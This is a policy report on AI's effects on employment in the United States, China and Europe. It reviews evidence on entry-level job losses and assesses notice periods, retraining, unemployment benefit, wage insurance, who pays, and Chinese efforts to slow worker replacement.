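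Education is the most serious challenge. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Recent graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, and employers may have noticed. Or AI may be especially good at the formal knowledge people acquire at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

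The pandemic explains part of the decline but probably not all of it. Among young workers, exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed occupations, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the 2020 gain, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their 2018 and 2019 levels.

It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers, which tend to be large. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 in ADP's payroll data. But the gaps in the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. The evidence is therefore strongest for employers in these industries, such as the insurer planning to replace 120 claims handlers.

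### Similar declines before generative AI

The same pattern has appeared without AI. Meng and Chen used government employment data to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 percent relative to what would be expected from the other groups. Using the same method, they found a fall of about 15 percent for the recession of 2001 and its aftermath, and about 18 percent for 2008–09.

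Employers in these industries therefore seem to cut back on beginners whenever business is poor, and a weak market for new hires could produce much the same figures as AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the two earlier slumps, but their employment has recently held up or grown slightly, which points towards AI. Meng and Chen consider the recent estimate for older workers imprecise and do not attribute the decline in beginners' employment to AI.

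### What Danish companies did

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) came closer to isolating AI's effect because they knew which workers used it. With Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support, accounting and software development. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how users and non-users had fared before and after chatbots arrived. Higher interest rates or a weak economy would affect both groups, so the comparison largely removes their effects.

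The Danish study found that chatbots had no effect on average earnings or hours, and ruled out an effect larger than 2 percent. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young staff more than other workplaces had. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, so they cannot show the effects of the more capable systems released since. The comparison is also imperfect because about 40 percent of workers at workplaces that did nothing to encourage chatbots had used them on the job. It would also miss any drop in hiring at companies without AI that lost customers to rivals with AI.

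Other studies of individual companies have produced conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite research that found American companies that adopted generative AI slowed hiring of junior staff, and another study that linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Researchers have also found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

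Together, the studies make it likely that AI had reduced some entry-level hiring in American offices by 2026, but not that AI explains the whole gap. They are a poor guide to China, where far more people work in factories and the job market for graduates was already weak. Neither the ShanghaiTech study of job advertisements nor the Tencent and Fudan survey measured how many jobs AI had removed in China.

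### What an exposure score predicts

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. In the one that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly used, a task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if this would also require additional software. Suppose a claims handler's job has 20 tasks, of which eight qualify fully and six need extra software:

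(8 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 20 = 0.55

A score of 0.55 does not mean that 55 percent of claims handlers will lose their jobs. It does not account for whether the employer will buy the software, whether customers will make more claims or whether the handlers will take on other work. It also covers only language models, so driverless taxis and robots in garment factories could each threaten thousands of jobs in occupations with low scores.

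In the payroll data, the number of young workers rose between November 2022 and June 2026 in about 30 percent of the occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed fifth. An official who had used the exposure scores to forecast a fall in every highly exposed occupation would have been wrong about three times in ten. For workers over 35, the scores were almost no help in predicting changes in employment.

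Scores based on what people do with AI may work better. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sorts conversations by whether users hand a task over to the AI or get help doing it themselves. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, with no similar fall where they mainly get help. But these data come from one company's products, and people may use other AI systems differently.

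Older predictions are a reason for caution. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American employment has since grown by more than 20 million. They were assessing what machines would be able to do, but many readers took the number as a forecast of unemployment.

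Forecasts for today's AI are still changing. In June 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the share of American jobs that generative AI could displace to more than 9 percent, or about 15 million jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). The timing is even harder to predict. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically delayed layoffs due to automation until recessions. Even an accurate forecast of how many jobs will go could therefore be off by years on the timing.

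### What an official could know about one project

Unlike an economist studying a whole country, an official reviewing a single project can ask for the business case. If the insurer's budget assumes that it will save 120 salaries, that is better evidence of its plans than any exposure score. But the plan depends on the insurer's own forecasts. Suppose it has 240 claims handlers. The table shows how many it would no longer need, depending on how much time the software saves on each claim and whether the number of claims grows.

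| Time saved per claim | Same number of claims | 20% more claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 | 38 |
| 40% | 96 | 67 |
| 50% | 120 | 96 |

These assumptions are all plausible, yet the highest result is three times the lowest. A supplier's demonstration might show a 50 percent saving that shrinks when the software has to process unusual claims or handwritten letters. The insurer may also give the handlers other work. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so officials who counted all the saved hours as job losses would have predicted losses that did not happen.

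The official also sees only one company's assessment. If the software lets the insurer cut its prices and win customers, rivals may dismiss workers whom that assessment doesn't cover. Jobs could also disappear at an outside call centre, perhaps in another country.

Officials could learn where the estimates go wrong by comparing each one with the company's headcount and hiring a year or two later. After a few hundred projects, they would know whether companies regularly report too few job losses and which kinds of software fall short of expectations. The State Council's employment plan already calls for this kind of tracking, but its guidelines on AI include no instruction to check the original forecasts.

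### Whether imperfect data are better than none

GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it will displace, although the bills in Congress depend on both. Supporters answer that governments cannot act sensibly without information. Mark Warner, one of the senators behind the national disclosure bill, said that "good policy starts with good data" (quoted in Urwin, 2025, *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*). The bill would require quarterly reports.

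Bad data can do harm, though. A legislator who took New York's result at face value would conclude that nobody in the state had lost a job to AI in a mass layoff. One who looked only at Challenger's May figures would conclude that AI caused two in five job cuts. A biased count can still reveal a trend if the bias stays the same, but employers' willingness to name AI as a cause changes with the mood of investors and the public, and would change again if naming it became expensive.

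Governments would get better data by asking employers what they did and leaving the question of cause to researchers. A company knows how many people it hired and dismissed in each occupation, how many departures it did not replace and when it introduced an AI system. It can misrepresent those facts less easily than its reasons, and an inspector can check them against payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not link job changes to each company's use of AI in the ADP data, because the companies were anonymous and the economists could not tell which ones used it. Meng and Chen call for records that link AI use to decisions about hiring, replacing and dismissing staff, which Denmark's surveys and registers already come close to providing.

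New York may start requiring private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. The form they file with the state now applies only to large layoffs. In August 2026 supporters of the AI Labor Information Act, which would create the requirement, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). China could collect similar facts through the special survey in its guidelines, but it would need to make answers compulsory and include companies that have not adopted AI, so that researchers could compare them with those that have.

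## Whether notice, retraining and income support help displaced workers

Economists have studied notice, retraining and income support for decades, but mostly in layoffs that predate generative AI and were caused by imports, recessions and older machines. Workers displaced in those layoffs could usually move to an occupation that the same force did not soon threaten. The results apply to AI only to the extent that workers can still make such moves.

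### Advance notice

The strongest study of notice, *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024), uses an age rule in Swedish collective agreements. Many private-sector office workers with ten years' service are entitled to an extra six months' notice if they are over 55. Workers laid off just after turning 55 are otherwise much like those laid off just before, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the rule.

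In layoffs from 2005 to 2016, workers just under the age limit got 6.7 months' notice, and those just over it got about 2.6 months more. The older group earned 11 percent more in the following calendar year. They did not start new jobs any sooner, but they stayed on the old payroll longer and so spent less time without work. Their new jobs also paid about 3 percent more. After two years the difference in earnings had disappeared.

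Some employers paid workers to accept shorter notice, so economists could compare the effects of notice and severance pay. Each extra month of notice reduced time out of work by 0.6 months over two years and raised pay in the next job by 1.7 percent. An extra month's salary in severance lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not raise pay in the next job. People seem to search for work more effectively while they still have a job.

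Chinese and American employers can in effect pay workers instead of giving them notice, which is a concern. China's proposed unemployment buffer period would also probably help workers more if it came before the job ended than after.

Notice lowers productivity, since workers put in less effort once they know they are leaving and spend time on job applications. Cederlöf and colleagues estimated that a worker's productivity falls by about a third after notification. Companies also kept some people longer than they needed them. The table shows the effect of the longer notice on total production, in months of the average wage per worker.

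| Effect | Months of wages |
|---|---|
| Less time out of work and better-paid new jobs | +1.16 |
| Lower productivity during notice | −0.49 |
| Workers leaving later than would be efficient | −0.38 |
| Net effect | +0.29 |

Longer notice clearly helped the workers, but the net gain to the economy is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An employer that has already installed AI could lose more from longer notice than employers in Sweden did, because the software would be doing much of the work of the people on notice.

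These Swedish workers were older, long-serving and well paid, and even the comparison group had more than half a year's notice. The study therefore provides little evidence on how 30 days' notice, rather than none, would affect a 28-year-old. It also could not measure whether companies hire less when notice is expensive.

American evidence covers shorter notice and a wider range of workers. The WARN Act, which took effect in 1989, seemed to change little in its first years, perhaps because employers needed time to learn about the law and see workers sue. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024), the share of displaced workers who received at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–91 to about 20 percent in 1992–93 and stayed there, so most still received less or none.

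Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, compared Americans given more than two months' notice of a layoff with similar people given one to two months. The share who left unemployment in the first 12 weeks was 7 percentage points higher in the group with longer notice, mainly because more of them went straight into another job.

Employers may give longer notice to the workers they value most, who would find new jobs easily anyway, so a simple comparison could overstate the benefits of notice. To avoid this bias, *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) uses the dates on which seven states passed their own notice laws between 2003 and 2019. The laws raised the chance of getting at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points. For workers who got that notice because of the law, the chance of being jobless immediately after the layoff fell by 4 to 7 points, and by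 about 9 points for low-skilled workers. Effects on later employment and pay were weaker.

State laws appear to lengthen notice more easily than they extend it to more workers. The Cleveland Fed found no visible effect when states required notice for more layoffs, though it looked at only three large states and had few survey respondents in each. It also found that the median notice rose by about 30 days when New York raised the required period from 60 to 90 days.

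Notice lets workers start looking for existing jobs before they lose their own. But if the insurer's 120 claims handlers have six months to look while every other insurer in the city is installing the same software, many will need a different occupation as well as more time.

### General retraining

In the largest American experiment on retraining, researchers randomly assigned more than 35,000 people at public job centres to one of three levels of help between 2011 and 2013. The first group could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get all of this and funding for a course. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results over the next 30 months.

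In one experiment, access to funded training did not significantly raise earnings. But this was a weak test of training itself, because many people who weren't offered funding found other ways to pay for it. Half of those offered funding took a course, compared with 41 percent of those offered only staff help. If training had raised earnings by $5,000 for each extra trainee, average earnings among everyone offered funding would have risen by only $450, which is easy to miss. More worryingly, only about 40 percent of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

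One-to-one help was cheaper and did better. Access to it raised earnings by 20 percent over 30 months according to surveys, or 7 percent over three years according to official records. On average, people offered this help spent only 27 more minutes with staff than those offered basic services. They also took more skills assessments and were more likely to gain a qualification, so the meetings may have helped them make better choices.

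Most participants had no education beyond high school and were looking for work when unemployment was about 8 percent, so an experienced claims handler might need different advice. But the result suggests that governments should not treat the number of training places as the main measure of help. China's target of 10 million subsidised places a year could encourage officials to do so.

### Retraining people who lost work to imports

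Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for basing aid on why people lost their jobs. Congress created it in 1962 for workers displaced by imports, and later versions combined retraining with long periods of income support.

Evaluations disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance worked. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared participants with other unemployed people over four years. By the end, participants were earning almost as much as the comparison group but had not made up for the income they lost while training. The estimated net cost to society was $53,802 per participant, excluding any benefit from freer trade.

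*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2022), a later study of 300,000 workers, found much more favourable results. It used the near-random assignment of applicants to government investigators, some of whom approved far more applications than others. Approved applicants earned $50,000 more in total over ten years, even though they gave up about $10,000 in income during training. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short.

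Hyman's comparison is more convincing because the lenient and strict investigators dealt with similar workers. It also followed people for longer, which matters because retraining costs most at the start. The earlier evaluation covered the recession after 2007, when even well-trained people struggled to find work. Training can therefore be worthwhile, but a government may have to support people through several years when the training appears to have failed.

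The programme's larger failure was that it reached few people. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

To qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States, workers had to show that imports had cost them their jobs, and officials could interpret that test as they liked. They approved none of the 26 applications filed in about the first six years. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent in the next two years, after Ronald Reagan became president. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

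China's State Council promises job services to workers whose jobs AI has replaced, so local officials will have to apply a similar test with even less guidance. An official short of money could turn away an insurance claims handler by deciding that the job was lost to a reorganisation in which AI was incidental. Leibenluft would make most help available to all displaced workers, with extra support for groups that suffer unusual harm. If help depended on whether AI caused the job loss, a well-paid professional replaced by AI could get more than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

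### Training for a particular industry

Sectoral training prepares people for jobs in one industry where local employers are hiring. Organisers typically screen applicants, teach technical skills and workplace habits, and help with problems such as childcare. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials among low-wage workers and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training. The gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations.

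Organisers have found it hard to repeat these results everywhere. In one American trial, four providers spent between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant; the most experienced produced large gains and another produced none. Organisers also screened applicants for the trials and chose those they expected to succeed, so the same course would probably help less if offered to everyone the insurer dismisses.

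These trials are also difficult to apply to AI job losses. A warehouse worker can gain a lot by moving to an entry-level technology job, but a claims handler who already earns an average office wage has less to gain and may accept a course that only prevents a large fall in pay.

### If AI reaches the next job too

AI could shorten the time workers have to recover the cost of retraining. Suppose a course costs a worker $10,000 in lost income and raises later pay by $3,000 a year, so that the worker breaks even after three years and four months. If AI takes over the new job after two years, the worker is $4,000 worse off than without the course and has to start again at an older age.

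Early evidence on retraining people from AI-exposed occupations is more encouraging than this example. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matched people on publicly funded American courses with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the comparison group. The return was 29 percent lower for trainees who aimed for jobs that were also highly exposed to AI.

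The revised version by Hyman and colleagues adds data for 2024. For people from exposed occupations, the return rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Most of the increase came from people moving to less exposed work, and a smaller part came from courses that teach people to work with AI.

The figures probably overstate the benefits of training somewhat. The sample in the first version includes only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters after leaving the programme, so it leaves out those who trained and stayed unemployed. Caseworkers chose who could train, and may have picked the most promising people. Labour was also scarce in 2022 and 2023, when employers were more willing to risk hiring someone with a new certificate, and trainees did not have to compete with the AI systems of late 2026.

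Even so, the pattern raises doubts about China's plan to train people mainly for work in the AI field. Some will do well there, but a displaced claims handler might be safer training as a nurse or an electrician. Nobody can be sure which occupations will stay safe, so short courses tied to actual vacancies are less risky than long ones based on a forecast. But Hyman found that the benefits of short courses faded, which a government could partly offset by letting people return to training several times instead of giving them one large grant.

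If AI eventually tends to replace all jobs, as Cai Fang expects, income support will have to do much more.

### Who gets unemployment benefit

China, the United States and Germany all link unemployment benefit to previous work, but they pay different amounts for different lengths of time. The table applies their rules to claims handlers with six years' service. The US example uses California's rules because each state sets its own benefit. The Chinese example assumes a local minimum wage of 2,500 yuan a month and a benefit of 90 percent of that, the level the central government has told provinces to move towards.

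| | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Below the local minimum wage | About half the old wage, up to $450 a week | 60% of the old net wage, or 67% with children |
| Maximum duration | 12 to 24 months, depending on contributions | 26 weeks | 12 months for most, up to 24 for older workers |
| Handler's old gross wage | 10,000 yuan a month | $1,200 a week | 4,000 euros a month |
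| Handler's benefit | 2,250 yuan a month | $450 a week | About 1,560 euros a month |
| Benefit as a share of old gross wage | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Handler's maximum total | 40,500 yuan over 18 months | $11,700 over 26 weeks | About 18,700 euros over 12 months |

The Chinese handler could receive about four months of their former wages in total, almost as much as the German and nearly twice as much as the Californian. But the money comes slowly, at 2,250 yuan a month, which may not cover rent in a large city. Chinese benefits replace a larger share of wages for low earners. A shop assistant who earned 4,000 yuan a month would get the same 2,250, or 56 percent of their former wage.

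China's larger problem is that most workers lack unemployment insurance. At the end of 2024, about 246 million of its 734 million workers had it, or about a third. In Germany, nearly all employees have it, apart from civil servants and people in very small jobs. Most employees in the United States have it too, but only about a quarter to a third of unemployed people receive benefits in a typical year, because the conditions are strict and some eligible people don't apply. Bhagia notes that most states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks, and some stop much earlier.

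Farmers account for part of the gap in China, but many migrant workers also lack unemployment insurance. Migrant workers have rural household registration but work outside farming, often in distant cities. In 2017 about 49 million of China's 287 million migrant workers had unemployment insurance. Workers are covered only if their employer registers them and pays contributions, and many migrants work for subcontractors without a written contract. A 1999 regulation also gave rural workers a one-off payment instead of the usual monthly benefit. Many provinces have since brought them under the ordinary rules, but that does not help workers whose employers never paid contributions.

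Couriers and ride-hailing drivers have a similar problem. China's trade union federation counted 84 million people in these and other new forms of work in 2023. Platforms usually treat them as contractors or hire them through other companies. These workers can join the pension and health schemes on their own, but unemployment insurance generally requires an employer. It is also hard to decide when a courier is unemployed, since one who loses half their orders to delivery robots can still log in every morning.

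The people most likely to need an AI-related benefit may therefore be outside the scheme. Permanent staff dismissed by the insurer can claim, but most ride-hailing drivers replaced by Baidu's driverless taxis probably cannot, and neither can a graduate who never found a first job. China has relaxed the rules before. In 2020 it created a temporary allowance for insured people, including migrant workers, who had not paid in for long enough or had used up their benefit.

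### Insurance against lower pay

Unemployment benefit ends when a person finds work, even if the new job pays much less. The Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005) pointed out that lower pay in the next job causes most of a displaced worker's financial loss. AI could increase this loss if experienced office workers have to move into occupations that make little use of their old skills.

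Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the gap between their old wages and lower wages in a new job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, eligible workers aged 50 or over could receive half that gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A claims handler whose pay fell from $1,200 to $900 a week would get $150 a week and reach the limit after about 67 weeks.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified found work faster and earned about $18,000 more over four years. According to Leibenluft's account of the study, the scheme brought the government more revenue than it cost, even before counting savings on other programmes such as disability insurance.

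The wage insurance result is one of the most promising for workers displaced by AI, because wage insurance rewards people for taking an available job instead of relying on a particular training course. But it helps only those who find a job, and it could encourage employers to offer lower wages if everyone qualified. None of the main proposals in China's guidelines or the six bills in Congress that GovAI reviewed centres on it.

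### What a funded buffer looks like

China's State Council has not said who would pay for its buffer period. European governments have paid for two kinds of buffer period. Short-time work keeps people in their jobs on reduced hours, and transfer schemes support them after they leave.

Under Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, a company facing a temporary fall in business cuts its employees' hours and pays them for the hours they still work. The public employment agency replaces 60 percent of the net pay they lose, or 67 percent for parents. If a worker without children went half-time and their net pay fell from 2,600 to 1,300 euros, the agency would pay 780 euros, for a total of 2,080. Nearly 6 million people were on the scheme in April 2020, early in the pandemic.

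Short-time work is good at preserving jobs when a company's troubles are temporary. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied an Italian scheme during the recession after 2008 and found that it kept many more people employed, on shorter hours, but gave them little protection once the subsidy ended. When a company's troubles were long-term, the scheme also kept workers in unproductive businesses and made it harder for more productive ones to recruit.

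Claims handling that software has taken over will not come back, so ordinary short-time work does not suit the insurer, and German rules would not normally allow it. Short-time work could help a company that needs fewer hours for a few months while it retrains people for other jobs.

Transfer schemes fit permanent job losses better, but their record is mixed. A 2006 official evaluation of Germany's labour market reforms found no clear sign that people in transfer companies found work faster than similar people who went straight onto unemployment benefit. Some employers may have used the schemes mainly to avoid lawsuits. Providing a year's income without good training or advice does little more than delay unemployment.

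An Austrian scheme had better results. When the state-owned steel industry cut thousands of jobs in the late 1980s, it set up a foundation that offered career guidance and then training that could last several years. The steel companies, the unemployment insurance fund and the workers who kept their jobs all helped pay for it. The economist Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found that participants had higher wages and better employment prospects for at least five years afterwards.

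The Austrian case and the American results on one-to-one help suggest that what people do during a buffer period matters at least as much as its length. A Chinese company that only kept its claims handlers at home on basic pay for six months would probably do little to help them.

### Who should pay

Each country divides the cost differently.

| | China | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
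| Wages during notice | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Severance | Employer, under national law | Employer, if it has promised it | Employer, often through a social plan |
| Unemployment benefit | Contributions from employers and workers | Mainly taxes on employers, higher for those whose workers claim more | Equal contributions from employers and workers |
| Public retraining | Government budgets and the insurance fund | Mostly the federal budget | Mostly the insurance fund |
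| Transition scheme | No funding set | No general scheme | Insurance fund and former employer |

The case for charging the company that adopts AI is that it gains from the decision and controls its timing. If others pay for the consequences, the company will dismiss some people whose work is worth more than the full cost of replacing them. Cederlöf and colleagues note that mandatory notice makes employers bear part of the cost of a layoff, whereas unemployment insurance does not if every company pays the same rate. America's variable tax has a similar purpose to mandatory notice.

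The Chinese insurer could afford to pay the benefits. If all 120 handlers claimed the maximum, the total would be 4.86 million yuan, about a third of the 14.4 million yuan the insurer would save in wages each year.

But the people who lose their jobs may not work for the company that adopts AI. An AI levy would miss workers dismissed by a struggling rival, unless officials could trace the dismissals back to that company. Like the tax Bernie Sanders proposed, it would also encourage companies to hide AI's role in job cuts and to shrink by not hiring, which costs them nothing under any of these systems.

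Spreading the cost avoids these problems, and it is fair to the extent that customers and taxpayers share the gains from AI. It is also cheap when few people lose their jobs. The benefits for the 120 handlers would cost each member of China's unemployment insurance scheme about 0.02 yuan. If AI displaced 10 million insured workers and each claimed as much as the handlers, the cost per member would be about 1,650 yuan. Workers with insecure jobs would then be paying heavily for other companies' savings, unless the government took more from profits or general taxes.

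Governments can combine the two approaches by charging companies for each dismissal, whatever the cause, and covering the rest from broad contributions or taxes. Employers would still pay when they replace people, and nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. The charge would have to stay moderate, because a company that expects to pay heavily for every dismissal may hire fewer people.

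## Whether the state can and should slow the replacement of workers

A charge on dismissals would still let companies decide when to automate. China's State Council wants officials to influence that timing as well, at least in labour-intensive industries. Neither the United States nor the European Union has given its officials that task, and Singapore's planners have ruled out slowing automation.

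Zhang Jie, the Renmin University economist, is confident that China can slow the replacement of workers, and cites the government's ability to regulate the pace of AI as one of the reasons not to panic. Officials have shown this ability with vehicles on public roads, but examples from offices are much harder to find.

### How an opinion reaches a company

A State Council opinion reaches companies through documents that other officials write. Ministries issue detailed rules, provinces publish their own plans, and standards bodies work out methods. At each step, officials can add numbers and consequences or pass the wording on unchanged.

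Hunan seems mostly to have passed down the State Council's instructions. Its October 2025 plan for AI stressed employment risk assessments, steering innovation towards job creation and "reducing the impact on employment", according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. The State Council had asked for the same three things in August. Repeating them puts the subject on city officials' agenda but gives those officials no threshold to apply.

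Officials set numerical limits on layoffs faster when money depends on them. Around the start of July 2026, the labour ministry and three other departments renewed a scheme that refunds part of the unemployment insurance contributions of companies that laid off few or no people the year before. Large companies can get back up to 30 percent and smaller ones up to 60 percent, Xinhua reported. By mid-August Jiangxi province had set its limit for layoffs at 5.5 percent of staff, or 20 percent for companies with no more than 30 insured employees, according to 凤凰网. The scheme dates from 2015, so Jiangxi had earlier rules to work from.

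The insurer that dismisses 120 of its 400 staff would far exceed the limit and lose the refund. If all 400 earned 10,000 yuan a month and contributions came to 1 percent of wages, the refund would be 144,000 yuan at the lower rate or 288,000 at the higher one. That is 1 or 2 percent of the 14.4 million yuan a year the insurer would save on the handlers' wages.

Technical standards can also become law, as happened with the labelling of AI-generated content between 2021 and 2025. Sheehan takes this as a model for employment assessments. But labelling was easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a video carries a label, while an official assessing jobs has to judge a company's forecast using the company's own figures. Labelling also had the backing of a strong regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, whereas labour and planning departments share responsibility for the guidelines.

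### Licences, reviews and state-owned companies

Officials have the most control over machines that need permission to operate in public. After the robotaxi dispute in Wuhan, the authorities only had to withhold approvals to slow Baidu down. They may also have pressed Meituan to limit its driverless delivery vehicles, as an industry representative told Scanlon in Beijing in November 2025.

This is a single second-hand account that cites no government order and gives no date or number of vehicles. The vehicles' cost and limitations could also explain a slow rollout. If the account is right, the government slowed a large company without publishing a promise that couriers could rely on or a decision that Meituan could challenge.

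Project reviews can have a similar effect. By the end of November 2025, officials in Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed how 13 major projects would affect employment, according to Beijing News' *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026). The developer assesses its own project first, then labour officials review the result and call in outside experts if necessary. One project, a platform for coordinating many small sources of electricity, went on hold.

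However, Tiantai's officials thought the platform would support too few jobs; they had not found that it would destroy any. The platform also had trouble registering a company in the county. A project that brought a new company to Tiantai might have passed easily even if it removed jobs in the next county.

The state can give direct instructions to companies it owns, since it appoints their managers. Its current instructions encourage both automation and hiring, which can conflict. The industry ministry (MIIT) wants state-owned companies under the central government to pioneer AI in manufacturing, according to its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Jiangsu province wants state-owned companies to recruit a growing share of graduates, Xinhua Daily reported. A state-owned insurer could do both by automating its claims department and finding other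 work for its recruits, though it would give up some of the savings.

### What officials have done since October

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised detailed AI plans for important industries and a guide to classifying AI uses. Zhu Yanran reported Wang as saying that projects would first target dangerous, dirty and exhausting work such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief. The October guidelines require officials to assess "application scenario projects" but do not define the term, and the guide could clarify which projects it covers.

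Jiangsu has gone further than most. Its new employment plan, *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划* (Jiangsu Provincial Government, 2026), dated 22 November, makes effects on jobs part of social stability risk assessments. In these assessments, officials judge whether a major decision could cause unrest, and they can postpone or drop it if the risk is too high. Under the October guidelines, an employment assessment has no such consequence. But the procedure suits large government decisions much better than a private company's software purchase, and the same plan promotes intelligent robots as an industry of the future.

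In September, before the guidelines, Jiangsu also told officials to explore a minimum level of human participation in labour-intensive industries. Beijing News stresses that this is only an idea and that no percentage has been set. Officials would have to decide whether to count people, hours or steps in production. If the rule required companies, including insurers, to keep 75 percent of their previous staff, the insurer could dismiss 100 people instead of 120. It would also have little reason to grow, because every new employee would raise the number it had to keep.

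### Where officials lose their grip

Local governments compete to attract the companies whose products replace workers, and in Jiangsu the labour department takes part. In 2026 the province held a contest for AI in recruitment and other personnel services, which drew 501 entries, and set up an investment fund for the industry with an initial 1 billion yuan (about $140 million). In August it brought officials from all 13 of its cities to Shanghai to seek investors, according to China Organisation and Personnel News.

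The targets for AI are also more specific than those for protecting jobs. MIIT wants 1,000 advanced AI agents for industry and 500 typical uses that other manufacturers can copy by 2027. It also encourages local governments to hand out vouchers for computing power and AI models. Eight government bodies signed the plan, but the labour ministry did not. None of the plan's 21 points requires an assessment of the risk to jobs, although one appendix promotes AI in clothing factories, which employ many people.

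China counted 10.52 million new urban jobs from January to September 2026, or 87.7 percent of the year's target, according to Zhejiang Online. But the official count is a poor measure of job losses, because it subtracts people who retire or die but not people who are dismissed. If 100 of the insurer's 120 handlers found other jobs, the local count would rise by 100. The other 20 would count as unemployed if they kept looking for work, but in a city of several million the unemployment rate would hardly change.

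The instructions on pace can also contradict each other. Under the guidelines, officials should promote AI where workers are scarce and be cautious where an industry is labour-intensive. Clothing manufacturing is often both labour-intensive and short of workers. Lou Lingtong, who manages a robotics company in Zhejiang, told Beijing News that clothing makers constantly have to replace people who retire or leave. Officials could therefore cite the guidelines to justify building a robot factory or, if they fear protests, holding back.

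The pressure is weakest for private office software, which a company can normally buy without a licence or a project review. Workers would often be the first to notice the software's effects, but they cannot form independent unions. The only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, so a Chinese union could hardly strike as Hyundai's union did.

The official union can still win concessions when the government supports it. In October the freight platform Zhongchu Zhiyun signed a collective contract on its algorithms after a meeting of workers' representatives, with guidance from labour officials and the union. The contract covers how the platform assigns loads, pays drivers and penalises them, Xinhua Daily reported. The terms apply to drivers who still have work, and the newspaper mentioned no limit on driverless lorries.

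Workers can also complain directly. Scanlon cites experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36 percent of queries, compared with 22 percent in the United States. This may help explain why taxi drivers in a busy city got a response. Claims handlers whose jobs disappear a few at a time are less visible and have fewer ways to cause disruption.

Large companies may respond to official and public expectations without being ordered to. In June 2026 the online retailer JD.com announced a plan to send 700,000 front-line workers to vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. But Zhang Ying points out that the company expects to need only about 10,000 people for that work, or one for every 70 trained.

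### Whether concern for jobs has slowed AI so far

The best evidence for Scanlon's view that fear of unrest may slow AI in China is the Wuhan freeze, which may have slowed Baidu's growth for several months but did not protect drivers from robotaxi competition for long. Baidu reported about 0.9 million robotaxi rides in the second quarter of 2024, just before the dispute, 1.1 million in the fourth quarter, and 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025.

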